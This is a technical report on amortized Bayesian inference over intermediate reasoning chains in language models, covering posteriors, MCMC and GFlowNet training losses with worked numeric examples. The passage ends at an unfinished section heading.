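# Amortized Bayesian inference over intermediate reasoning in language models

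## Latent variables, posteriors and learned samplers

Amortized Bayesian inference over intermediate reasoning is a way to train a language model to write the text between a question and its answer. That text may be a one-line reason, a chain of thought (working that the model writes out before it answers) or a series of calls to a tool such as a calculator. Training data usually contain only the question and the right answer, so researchers treat the missing text as an unobserved variable, work out which texts would best account for the answer, and train a network to produce such texts directly. Most later discussion starts from the version in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023).

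Throughout this report, X is the question or prompt, Z is the intermediate text, and Y is the answer. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, X is the film review line "A deeply moving storyline", Z is the remark that the review expresses personal feelings, and Y is the label "subjective".

### Why the middle is harder than the end

A language model is a network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

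p(w1 … wN) = p(w1) · p(w2|w1) · … · p(wN|w1 … wN−1)

Sampling from this distribution is easy. Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so drawing tokens in order until the model produces an end marker gives an exact sample. If the opening is fixed, drawing the remaining tokens in the same way gives an exact sample of the continuation given that opening.

Left-to-right sampling no longer works when the ending is fixed. In another example from Hu and colleagues, the text opens with "The cat was hungry" and closes with "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and the task is to write the sentence in the middle. A model sampling from left to right does not condition on the ending, so it may well write a middle sentence in which the cat doesn't eat. Drawing even the first word of the middle with the correct probability requires knowing, for each candidate word, the total probability of all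 continuations that begin with that word and lead into the given ending. The model can quickly compute the probability of any one complete text, but it has no quick way to sum the probabilities of all of them.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses but the data do not record. Here it is Z, and one sampled value of Z is a chain. The language model whose probabilities define everything below is the base model, p. It supplies two ingredients. The prior over chains, p(Z|X), is how probable the base model finds a chain before anybody has told it the answer. The likelihood, p(Y|X,Z), is how probable it finds the answer after reading the question and the chain. Their product is the joint probability of chain and answer, and summing the joint over all chains gives the probability of the answer:

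p(Y|X) = Σ p(Z|X) · p(Y|X,Z), summed over Z

The posterior over chains is each chain's share of that sum, by Bayes' rule:

p(Z|X,Y) = p(Z|X) · p(Y|X,Z) / p(Y|X)

In a simple example, a question has only three possible reasoning chains. The base model usually writes the first, which seldom leads to the right answer, and rarely writes the third, which nearly always does.

| Chain | Prior | Probability of the right answer | Joint | Posterior |
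|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 5/12 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1/4 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.36 | 1 |

The joint column sums to 0.36. This sum is the normalizer, C(X), and dividing the joint values by it gives the posterior probabilities. C(X) is also the probability of a right answer when the chain is sampled from the prior. When the chain is sampled from the posterior, that probability rises to 1/3 · 0.2 + 5/12 · 0.5 + 1/4 · 0.9 = 0.50.

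That rise was guaranteed, because reweighting chains by their likelihood always raises the average likelihood unless every chain leads to the answer equally often. A gain on a question whose answer was used to compute the weights is therefore no evidence that the favored chains are good reasoning. Sampling from the posterior also doesn't maximize accuracy. Always using chain 3 would score 0.90, but the posterior gives chain 1 a probability of one third because the base model is so likely to write it.

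Everything in the table comes from the base model, including the column used for reweighting. If the base model assigns high probability to the right answer given a nonsensical chain, the exact posterior favors that chain, a problem known as misspecification. In conference slides with the same title as their paper, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024) list the assumption that the base model is a "good" model of the world as one of the method's limitations.

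A model can use several chains to answer a question X by averaging over them. If a sampler q produces the chains Z, the prediction for the answer Y is Σ q(Z|X) · p(Y|X,Z), which is model averaging. In practice, one draws a few chains, lets the base model answer after each, and takes the average or the most common answer.

### Why nobody lists the chains

Real questions have far more than three possible chains. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, and the normalizer is a sum over all of them. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a simpler example. Finding the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love" requires summing over every possible text of that length with that ending, and the number of these texts grows exponentially with the length.

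When a model's next word depends only on a bounded summary of the past, such as the last two words, dynamic programming can sum over all the paths efficiently. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that no such shortcut works for left-to-right models in general, unless much of accepted complexity theory is wrong. The proof uses a logical formula in m yes-or-no variables and a model that writes m random bits to set them. The model then stops immediately if the setting satisfies the formula, and otherwise writes one more symbol before stopping. Each next-token probability is easy to compute. But the probability that the text stops right after the m bits equals the number of satisfying settings divided by 2^m, so computing it exactly would count the solutions of any formula, which is #P-hard. This problem is a special case of filling in the middle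 of a text between a fixed start and a fixed end.

This worst-case result rules out a general exact method that reweights next-token probabilities from left to right, but it does not show that the chains for an ordinary arithmetic question are hard to sum over.

The difficulty also comes from generating text left to right. *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses models that learn to fill masked positions anywhere in a text. Given the known answer at the end, such a model can fill in the reasoning before it. Fine-tuning the eight-billion-parameter model LLaDA on these reasoning chains raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 14.9%, compared with 13.4% for chains written by people. However, the chains come from the diffusion model's own posterior, so they do not directly help someone who wants the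 posterior of an ordinary language model.

### Sampling one question at a time

One can draw posterior samples without computing the normalizer. The simplest method, rejection sampling, draws a chain from the prior, lets the base model answer, and keeps the chain only if the answer is right. The kept chains are exact posterior samples. In the three-chain example, this takes an average of 1/0.36, or about 2.8, attempts per sample. Rejection takes more attempts on the harder questions, where it is needed most. If the base model finds the answer once in 100,000 attempts, each sample takes an average of 100,000 attempts.

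Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the usual alternative. It moves between candidates, accepting or rejecting each proposed move so that it visits every candidate in proportion to its target probability. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, applied one form of MCMC, Metropolis-Hastings, to language models. Their sampler picks a random position in the current text, keeps everything before it, and rewrites the rest. It then decides whether to accept the new text using the ratio of the new and old texts' target weights, corrected for how likely each text is to be proposed from the other. The normalizer cancels because it appears in both weights.

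For the three chains, the rule is simpler if each proposal is a fresh draw from the prior, because the prior then cancels too and only the likelihoods are left. A move from chain 1 to chain 3 is always accepted, and the reverse move is accepted with probability 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Over a long walk, chain 1 takes up a third of the steps, which matches its posterior probability.

Karan and Du warn that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially when the starting point or the proposals are poor, and that high-dimensional spaces, such as the space of long texts, make this worse. To limit the computation, they build the text block by block, with a limited number of steps for each block. They sample from a sharpened version of the base model's own distribution, not the posterior given an answer, but the sampling procedure is the same, so the computation it takes is a fair guide. On MATH500,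 a set of competition problems, the method generates up to 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The gap in elapsed time is wider. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, measured 28 and 18 times the latency of ordinary decoding for two seven-billion-parameter models on the same problems. Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng (2026), in *PreSTO*, timed a newer nine-billion-parameter model on programming problems and found that 10, 20 and 30 steps per block took 6.5, 12.2 and 18.4 times as long per prompt as drawing a single sample. The growth is near-linear because no step can start until the previous one has been accepted or rejected.

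More efficient samplers have reduced this latency. Azizi and colleagues extend many candidate texts in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. For the same two models, they cut latency to about 1.5 times that of ordinary decoding with no loss of accuracy on MATH500. It is less clear whether the method would work as well for a posterior given an answer, because it needs a useful score for unfinished texts. The sharpened distribution provides one at every token, but an answer comes only at the end. Horvitz and colleagues found that, in the left-to-right models they tested, the probability of the right answer was a poor predictor of a chain's eventual correctness until late in the chain.

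Rejection sampling and MCMC have a more basic problem than speed. To sample from p(Z|X,Y), both need the answer Y, which is unknown for a new question.

### Paying once

Amortized inference trains a single network, the sampler q, to produce approximate posterior samples for any input, instead of doing inference from scratch for each question. It is called "amortized" because the computation used to train q is spread over many uses.

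In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) noted that people and robots face many similar inference problems, so it helps to do some computation beforehand and answer quickly afterwards. Their learned models were fast but "possibly biased", and they corrected the bias by using the models as proposals in a Metropolis-Hastings sampler. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) applied the idea to human reasoning. They observed that most inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same query twice takes twice as much computation. They told 146 people about a hierarchy of army officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe, and asked who had probably defected. When a simple query came before a harder one that contained it, people's answers to the first predicted their answers to the second (a correlation of 0.28, but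 negligible when the order was reversed). A second experiment also found faster answers. The effect is modest, and people seem to be reusing a stored result rather than a trained network.

The network version comes from a separate line of work, which *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) traces to the Helmholtz machine of 1995. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), which introduced the variational autoencoder, trains a "recognition model" jointly with the model that generates the data. The recognition model takes a data point, such as an image, and returns an approximate posterior over the latent variables behind it. The two lines of work had joined by 2019, when *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* called the sharing of one such network across all data points amortized variational inference and credited Gershman and Goodman with the term.

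Hu and colleagues applied the scheme to text. Their sampler is a copy of the base language model that they fine-tune as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce objects with probability proportional to a given reward. The reward here is the joint probability from the table above. The sampler can take X and Y together as input, as in filling the gap in a story, or X alone. With X alone, it can produce chains for questions nobody has answered yet, which is why Hu and colleagues call it a Bayesian model.

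A trained sampler can draw a reasoning chain with no more compute than ordinary left-to-right sampling. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) reports that, for the sharpened target, a model trained on samples from the slow procedure could match or exceed that procedure's results with much less compute per question. However, MCMC is guaranteed to converge to the target distribution if run long enough, whereas drawing more chains from a trained network does not correct its error on a question. Part of this error is the amortization gap, the loss from using one network for every input (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018, *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*).

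### Two ways to be wrong

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a sampler is from its target, and it has two directions. Writing π for the posterior:

forward KL(π‖q) = Σ π(Z) · log(π(Z)/q(Z))

reverse KL(q‖π) = Σ q(Z) · log(q(Z)/π(Z))

Both are zero when the sampler matches the posterior exactly. The forward direction averages over the posterior, so it punishes a sampler for missing chains that the posterior contains. The reverse direction averages over the sampler's own output and punishes it for producing chains that the posterior finds improbable. With natural logarithms, the three-chain example gives:

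| Sampler | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The posterior (1/3, 5/12, 1/4) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The prior (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Chains 1 and 2 only (4/9, 5/9, 0) | infinite | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Chain 3 only (0, 0, 1) | infinite | 1.39 | 0.90 |

The sampler that never produces chain 3 has a tolerable reverse KL but an infinite forward KL. The opposite fault is producing a bad chain too often. If a fourth, junk chain has posterior probability 0.0001, and a sampler produces it a fifth of the time but otherwise samples the first three chains in proportion to their posterior probabilities, the forward KL is only 0.22 and the reverse KL is 1.34. The last row of the table shows that a sampler can have excellent accuracy and still be far from the posterior.

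The available samples determine which direction of KL divergence one can use. Reverse KL needs only chains drawn from the sampler itself, and the unknown normalizer just adds a constant to the objective. Forward KL needs samples from the posterior, which are hard to get.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew a billion responses from a model with 0.8 billion parameters and kept those that showed some rare behavior, such as a profane word. This gave them exact posterior samples, which they used to measure the KL divergence of learned samplers in both directions. No method got close to the posterior with little compute. GFlowNet training did no better overall than plain fine-tuning on samples from rejection, and its one advantage, a lower reverse KL at the largest budget, was within the margin of error. The setting is harder than Hu and colleagues' in one way, because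 a response either showed the behavior or did not, while the joint probability that Hu and colleagues used gives partial credit before any chain succeeds. It is also narrower, because each sampler was trained for one prompt and not reused across questions. The result is a good reason not to assume that a sampler has reached the posterior just because its training objective targets it, though it does not refute amortized inference over chains.

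## What a sampler that sees only the question learns

Hu and colleagues call a sampler that sees only the question a Bayesian model and describe its chains as "conditionally sampled 'parameters' that transform X into Y". Model averaging over chains then resembles averaging predictions over several parameter settings in Bayesian statistics. They liken the sampler to the earlier language model cascades and deep language networks, but in both of these the parameters are something other than the intermediate text.

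### Parameters and hidden texts

A language model cascade is a program that makes random draws, some of which are strings of text from a language model. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term to describe several prompting methods in a common way. The simplest cascade in the paper takes a question, draws a thought, and then draws an answer. Longer ones add a verifier that checks each step of the reasoning, or a call to a calculator. In another, a language model controls both players in a game of Twenty Questions. LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, solved 29% of the tasks in this game.

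The thought in a cascade is a latent variable, and summing over thoughts gives the model average:

p(Y|X,D) = Σ p(Z|X,D) · p(Y|X,Z,D), summed over Z

D is a set of worked examples that the user puts in the prompt or uses for fine-tuning, and the parameters are the network's weights. Dohan and colleagues called efficient inference the core technical challenge and evaluated only rejection sampling. They proposed training a language model to fill in the unknown strings, which is close to what Hu and colleagues did a year later.

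*Joint Prompt Optimization of Stacked LLMs using Variational Inference* (Sordoni, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduces deep language networks, which treat each call to a language model as one layer of a network. The first layer takes the question and a prompt and generates a hidden text Z. The second layer takes the question, the hidden text and another prompt, and generates the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting is the special case in which the first prompt is "Let's think step by step" and the second is "The answer is". Training keeps the language model's weights fixed and searches for better wordings of the two prompts. To score a candidate wording, Sordoni and colleagues need hidden texts that fit the known answer. They have the language model propose some, partly by showing it the answer, and weight each proposal by its prior times its likelihood.

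The prompts in a deep language network are parameters in the usual sense. They are the same for every question, so changing their wording to suit one training example changes the predictions for all the others. The hidden text is generated anew for each question, like the activations of a hidden layer rather than its weights. Hu and colleagues' Z corresponds to this hidden text. They presumably call Z a parameter because fixing it picks out one particular way of getting from X to Y, but a Z drawn for one question isn't used to answer the next.

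### One answer or several

What q can learn depends on what it takes as input and on how many answers the data contain for each question.

A sampler q that takes both X and Y, as in filling the gap in a story, performs ordinary amortized inference. It cannot predict the answer Y, because it needs Y as input.

Suppose instead that q takes only X, and that every question has exactly one right answer. The answer is then a function of the question, so the posterior is too, and in principle omitting Y from the input loses no information. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) extends this to questions with many acceptable answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, by conditioning on the event that the answer belongs to the acceptable set. The likelihood of a chain is then the total probability of all acceptable answers given that chain, and the posterior again depends only on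 the question.

This works in principle for any question, but on a new one the network has to do more than inference. During training, the loss function uses the right answer. Afterwards, q must favor chains that lead to the right answer without being given it, which is possible only if its weights have captured some regularity that carries over to new questions. For a sum such as 7 + 5 − 3, a general procedure is enough, because q can write the right calculator calls without encoding the result, 9. For a question about the year of an obscure treaty, favoring chains that end in the right year more or less requires having the year stored somewhere.

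In the remaining case, q takes only X and the data contain several answers to the same question. Annotators may disagree about whether a review is subjective, or one story opening may have several endings. Each answer has its own posterior, but q must use a single distribution over chains for all of them. The same problem arises when every question has one right answer but the network cannot distinguish two questions with different answers, so it gives both the same distribution. How q trades off these posteriors depends on the training loss.

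### The compromise between answers

Unless a source is named, the derivations from here on are this report's own. Let d(Y|X) be the fraction of the data for question X that has answer Y, and let π_Y(Z) be the posterior p(Z|X,Y).

Training q on posterior samples minimizes the forward KL divergence, averaged over the answers in the data:

Σ d(Y|X) · KL(π_Y‖q) = constant − Σ m(Z) · log q(Z|X)

The left sum runs over answers and the right sum over chains, with m(Z) = Σ d(Y|X) · π_Y(Z). The right-hand side is smallest when q equals m, the mixture of the posteriors weighted by how often each answer occurs. In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) state the equal-weight version for two distributions and compare a mixture to a logical "OR", because an outcome needs support from only one component.

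Substituting Bayes' rule for each posterior gives a more revealing form:

m(Z) = p(Z|X) · Σ [d(Y|X) / p(Y|X)] · p(Y|X,Z), summed over Y

Here p(Y|X) is the base model's probability of the answer averaged over its own chains, which may differ from its probability when it answers directly. If p(Y|X) matches the data for every answer, each ratio in brackets is 1, the likelihoods sum to 1, and m(Z) equals the prior, p(Z|X). Since q starts as a copy of the base model, forward-KL training would then begin at its optimum, and q would change only through sampling noise.

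Trajectory balance, a standard loss for training GFlowNets, leads to a different compromise. For one question, chain and answer, the loss is

(c + log q(Z|X) − log R_Y(Z))²

where R_Y(Z) = p(Z|X) · p(Y|X,Z) is the reward and c is a learned estimate of the log of the normalizer. *Trajectory balance* (2022) proves that q samples in proportion to the reward at the global minimum, provided that the training chains come from a distribution with full support, meaning one that gives every chain some probability. That result assumes a fixed reward for each chain. With several answers, the same chain earns different rewards on different occasions, and the value that minimizes an average squared error is the mean. If the distribution of training chains is fixed and does not depend on the answer, the minimum therefore satisfies

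c + log q(Z|X) = Σ d(Y|X) · log R_Y(Z), summed over Y

Because c is free to adjust, this can hold for every chain at once. The rewards differ from the posteriors only by factors that are the same for all chains, so exponentiating gives

q(Z|X) ∝ Π π_Y(Z)^d(Y|X), a product over Y

which is the normalized geometric mean of the posteriors. Giving each answer its own free c leads to the same result. So does subtrajectory balance, the variant Hu and colleagues use, because there too the answer enters only through log rewards inside a square.

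Parts of this are already in the literature. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) notes that a random reward in effect replaces log R with its expected value, and Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) state the resulting distribution as a proposition in *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows*. The target stays the same when the training chains come from the sampler itself. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022) proved in *GFlowNets and variational inference* that the expected gradient of trajectory balance for the sampler is then proportional to that of the reverse KL divergence, whose minimizer is again the geometric mean. The target would change if the training distribution depended on the answer. For example, if a replay buffer (a store of past chains) paired each chain only with the answer it came with, the average of the log rewards would use different weights for different chains.

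The three-chain example shows both compromises. The base model gives the right answer, A, a probability of 0.36. Suppose a second answer, B, has the remaining 0.64, and the data contain the two answers in those proportions.

| | Prior | Posterior given A | Posterior given B | Mixture | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.629 |
| Chain 2 | 0.300 | 0.417 | 0.234 | 0.300 | 0.324 |
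| Chain 3 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.048 |
| Chance of A | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The mixture reproduces the prior exactly. The geometric mean cuts the probability of chain 3 by half, although the data agree perfectly with the base model, and its predictions are slightly worse as a result. Rewriting the geometric mean shows why:

q(Z|X) ∝ p(Z|X) · exp(−KL(d‖p(·|X,Z)))

The KL divergence compares the answer frequencies in the data with the answer probabilities after a single chain. A chain keeps its weight only if it leads to each answer about as often as that answer occurs in the data. Chain 3 leads to A nine times out of ten, so it loses weight when the answers in the data are mixed. In the mixture, different chains can lead to different answers, as long as their average matches the data.

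The effect is much stronger when chains commit to an answer, as most worked solutions do. With the same 36/64 split, if a committed chain gives the other answer a probability of only 0.001, the geometric mean multiplies the prior of a chain that argues for B by about 0.08, and that of a chain that argues for A by about 0.01. A chain that leaves the two answers equally likely gets a factor of 0.5. So where the data contain conflicting answers, this loss pushes the sampler toward text that doesn't settle the question, which is a drawback if we want to read that text as a reason for the answer.

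The same problem arises outside language. In *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021) studied samplers that lack part of the evidence, typically the later observations in a time series. They call the resulting loss the conditioning gap and stress that neither a larger network nor a more flexible family of distributions can close it. When two posteriors are well separated, the best shared sampler under reverse KL concentrates between them, in a region to which both assign low probability. In experiments on traffic flow, handwritten digits and flying vehicles, supplying the missing evidence improved the learned models. Bayer and colleagues also point out that the gap vanishes only when the missing evidence is independent of the latent variable given the rest. For chains, this would mean that the chain has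 no bearing on the answer, so there would be little point in sampling one.

### What the labels add

The mixture result limits how much a sampler can gain from training. The distance it moves from the prior cannot exceed the distance between the answers in the data and the base model's own answers:

KL(m‖p(Z|X)) ≤ KL(d(Y|X)‖p(Y|X))

The bound follows from comparing two joint distributions of (Z, Y). Y comes from the data in one and from the base model in the other, and Z then comes from the posterior in both. Because the two differ only in the distribution of Y, the divergence between them equals the right-hand side, and discarding Y cannot increase it. With a single right answer, the right-hand side becomes −log p(Y|X), the surprisal of the label under the base model. If the base model already gets a question right 99% of the time, that question can move the sampler's distribution over Z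 by at most about 0.01 in natural-log units.

Any gain must therefore come from information in the labels that the base model's answer probabilities lack. Suppose the data in the three-chain example give A 90% of the time, against the base model's 36%. The mixture becomes 0.375, 0.398 and 0.227, and the chance of A rises to 0.48. Training on the geometric mean gives 0.47. Both are clear improvements but remain far below 0.90, because the sampler can only change how often each chain appears, while the probability of each answer given a chain still comes from the base model.

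Hu and colleagues write that their method "improves inference but not the knowledge in the LM". That is fair to the extent that the base model supplies both the prior and the likelihood and stays fixed while q trains. But the labels are a second source of knowledge, and q retains what it learns from them. If q learns from ten labeled reviews what "subjective" means in a particular dataset, and writes chains that fit that usage, it adds information that even exact inference under the base model alone would not have produced.

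Questions with one right answer leave more room for improvement, because the base model is rarely certain and almost every label adds information. The improvement on training questions is only the guaranteed rise described in the previous section. Improvement on new questions depends on whether the pattern in the labels carries over to them. If the network cannot predict from the questions how the labels vary, and the base model already has the overall proportions right, the mixture is just the prior again.

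The geometric mean does not satisfy the bound. In the table above, it moved away from the prior even though the labels carried no new information. A change in the sampler's output after GFlowNet training therefore does not by itself show that q has learned something from the labels, at least when the data contain conflicting answers.

### Averaging over chains, tasks and weights

Averaging over chains is the Bayesian part of the scheme. When the chains are drawn from the posterior given an observed answer Y, the average is a posterior predictive probability, which is the probability that a second answer, drawn after the same hidden chain, would take a given value. In the three-chain example, 0.50 is the probability that the second answer is right, given that the first was.

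For a new question there is no first answer to condition on. One might hope that the training pairs take its place, but in this model they cannot. Each question has its own chain, drawn independently of the others, and the base model is fixed. Writing D for all the training pairs, exact Bayesian inference gives

p(Y|X,D) = Σ p(Z|X) · p(Y|X,Z), summed over Z

so D drops out. A strict Bayesian who accepted the base model, and kept the training pairs out of its prompt, would learn nothing from them about a new question. Whatever q does better than the prior on a new question, it does because a neural network has generalized from one question to another, and nothing in the latent variable model describes that step.

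Learning from earlier examples in a Bayesian way requires a latent variable that the examples share. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used such a variable to explain in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. One of their examples is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". In their model, the author of a document first draws a concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography, and then writes every sentence under it. A network that has learned to predict such documents must infer the concept from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over concepts:

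p(output|prompt) = Σ p(concept|prompt) · p(output|concept, prompt)

This has the same form as the average over chains, but here the evidence accumulates. If each example is four times as probable under "name, then nationality" as under the only alternative, three examples multiply the odds by 64. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the average converges on the right concept and the most probable prediction is optimal. The proof requires the examples to distinguish the right concept from every other by more than the error introduced by stringing unrelated sentences together, since ordinary documents seldom contain such sequences. It also assumes that the network fits its training distribution perfectly and that each concept generates text by a hidden Markov model, which is far simpler than real prose. On a small synthetic dataset with this design, transformers and an older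 type of network both learned in context. Removing the concept structure from the data showed that it was crucial to this ability.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a consistency check to test whether large language models really average over tasks in this way. For example, one can show a model 50 tosses of a biased coin and ask for the probability of heads on a later toss. One then has the model invent 25 further tosses, adds them to the prompt and asks again, averaging the answers over many such runs. The invented tosses contain no new information, so the average prediction should not change for any Bayesian who treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant. This is called the martingale property.

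Most of the models Falck and colleagues tested, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, roughly passed with 25 invented tosses. GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 invented tosses, the predictions drifted more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They also acknowledged that small errors compound, since a model that departs from Bayesian behavior on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

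Later work mostly treats violations as a matter of degree. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that a violation adds a measurable amount of prediction error, and that a model can predict nearly as well as a Bayesian while being sensitive to the order of its examples. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) replaces the strict requirement with weaker conditions that need to hold only in the limit of many observations. This approach seems more useful for chain samplers too, since no trained network will match a posterior exactly.

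A similar check is possible for a sampler that takes both X and Y. The check draws answers from the base model, draws a chain from q for each answer, and compares the pooled chains with chains drawn from the prior. If q is correct, the two sets should have the same distribution by the mixture identity, so a difference would reveal an error in q without the need to compute a posterior. Passing would not prove q correct, because a sampler that ignores Y and copies the prior would also pass. A sampler that takes only X has no answer to condition on, so the check does not apply to it.

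A Bayesian treatment of q itself would place a prior on its weights φ, compute the posterior p(φ|D) from all the training pairs, and average the predictions of many samplers, each with its own φ. In this scheme, the training pairs do inform the answer to a new question, through the φ that all questions share. Hu and colleagues instead fit a single set of weights in each training run, which is a point estimate. They repeat their experiments with different random seeds, but they do this to report how much accuracy varies, not to combine the predictions.

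This matters for their suggestion that drawing multiple samples from the trained sampler can quantify epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more data would reduce. The spread of answers across chains reflects uncertainty about which line of reasoning applies to a question, but not about whether q learned the right thing from ten labels. When the base model's answer probabilities match the data, the forward-KL target is the prior whether there are ten training pairs or ten million, so the chains vary just as much in both cases.

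## How the sampler is trained

The normalizer is too large a sum to compute, and the training methods differ in how they avoid computing it. GFlowNet losses compare chains with one another, so that the normalizer either cancels or is learned as one more number. Variational methods replace the probability of the answer with a lower bound that can be estimated from sampled chains. The gradients of rejection sampling and ordinary reinforcement learning also point toward a posterior over chains.

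### Balance along a text

Hu and colleagues compute the reward as R(Z) = p(XZY), the base model's probability of the question, chain and answer in sequence. This differs from the joint probability of the chain and answer given the question only by the constant factor p(X), which doesn't change the target distribution.

A GFlowNet builds an object in steps. For text, each step adds a token to a partial chain or completes it with a stop symbol, ⊤, so the partial chains form a tree rooted at the empty chain. *Trajectory balance* compares the probabilities in such a structure to water running through pipes. The flow F(s) through a partial chain s is the total reward of all complete chains that begin with s, so the flow at the root is the normalizer C(X). If the water at each junction divides in proportion to the flows beyond it, the amount reaching each complete chain equals its reward. A sampler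 that chooses tokens in the same proportions therefore draws each complete chain Z with probability R(Z)/C(X).

Detailed balance states this as a condition on a single step from s to a longer partial chain s′:

F(s) · q(s′|s) = F(s′)

When several routes lead to the same object, as when a molecule can grow from either end, the right side also includes a factor for the probability of each route. Text written from left to right has only one route to each partial chain, so this factor is 1.

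Multiplying the conditions along a whole chain cancels the intermediate flows and leaves C(X) · q(Z|X) = R(Z). The trajectory balance loss in the previous section is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability* (Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to the stretch between any two points in a sampled chain. Its subtrajectory balance loss weights each stretch by λ to the power of its length. A λ near zero puts nearly all the weight on single steps, and a very large λ puts nearly all of it on the whole chain.

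The choice of λ trades bias against variance. A single-step loss has little noise but relies on the network's own estimates of the flows, which are wrong early in training. A whole-chain loss uses the true reward, but everything after a given token adds noise to that token's training signal. A chain of n steps has n(n+1)/2 stretches, but using them all adds little computation, because Madan and colleagues get the gradient for all of them from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

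### The loss for a chain that can stop anywhere

Any prefix of a chain is itself a possible chain, since the sampler could have stopped there. Using an earlier modification of the loss, Hu and colleagues exploit this to avoid estimating flows at all. At the optimum, the flow that stops at a prefix equals the reward for stopping there:

F(z1:i) · q(⊤|z1:i) = R(z1:i⊤)

Here z1:i stands for the first i tokens. Solving for F and substituting into subtrajectory balance, with λ = 1, gives the loss for a chain of n tokens:

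L(Z) = Σ ( log [ R(z1:i⊤) · q(zi+1|z1:i) ⋯ q(zj|z1:j−1) · q(⊤|z1:j) / ( R(z1:j⊤) · q(⊤|z1:i) ) ] )², summed over 0 ≤ i < j ≤ n

The factors are as follows:

- R(z1:i⊤) is the reward for stopping after i tokens, which is the base model's probability for the question, those i tokens and then the answer.
- R(z1:j⊤) is the same for the longer prefix of j tokens.
- The run of q factors from zi+1 to zj is the sampler's probability of extending the shorter prefix to the longer one.
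- q(⊤|z1:i) and q(⊤|z1:j) are the sampler's probabilities of stopping at the shorter and at the longer prefix.

Once the sampler has reached z1:i, it can stop there or continue to z1:j and then stop. The term for i and j is zero when the ratio of the probabilities of these two outcomes equals the ratio of their rewards.

A chain of two tokens is enough to check this. Suppose the sampler can write only the empty chain, "a" and "a b", with rewards 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12. The normalizer is 0.20, so sampling in proportion to reward means probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Token by token, the sampler stops immediately with probability 0.1 and writes "a" with probability 0.9. After "a" it stops with probability 1/3 and writes "b" with probability 2/3. After "a b" it always stops. The sampled chain "a b" contributes three terms:

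| Prefixes compared | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Empty and "a" | 0.02 · 0.9 · 1/3 = 0.006 | 0.06 · 0.1 = 0.006 |
| "a" and "a b" | 0.06 · 2/3 · 1 = 0.040 | 0.12 · 1/3 = 0.040 |
| Empty and "a b" | 0.02 · 0.9 · 2/3 · 1 = 0.012 | 0.12 · 0.1 = 0.012 |

All three ratios are 1, so their logarithms and the loss are 0. A sampler that made each of its two choices by tossing a fair coin would have ratios of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/12, and a loss of about 9.9. These ratios are all below 1 because this sampler stops too early, and the gradient moves probability from stopping to continuing.

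The implication also runs the other way. When i = 0, the q factors in the numerator multiply to q(Z|X), so zero loss on every chain means that

q(Z|X) / R(Z) = q(⊤|empty) / R(⊤)

The right side is the same for every chain, so q is proportional to R. The normalizer doesn't appear in the loss, but the base model has to score the answer after every prefix of a chain, not only after the full chain.

For text, little of this is specific to GFlowNets. Hu and colleagues note that their loss is equivalent to path consistency, an older objective from a form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for randomness. Their method differs from reward maximization in its target distribution.

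### Where the training chains come from

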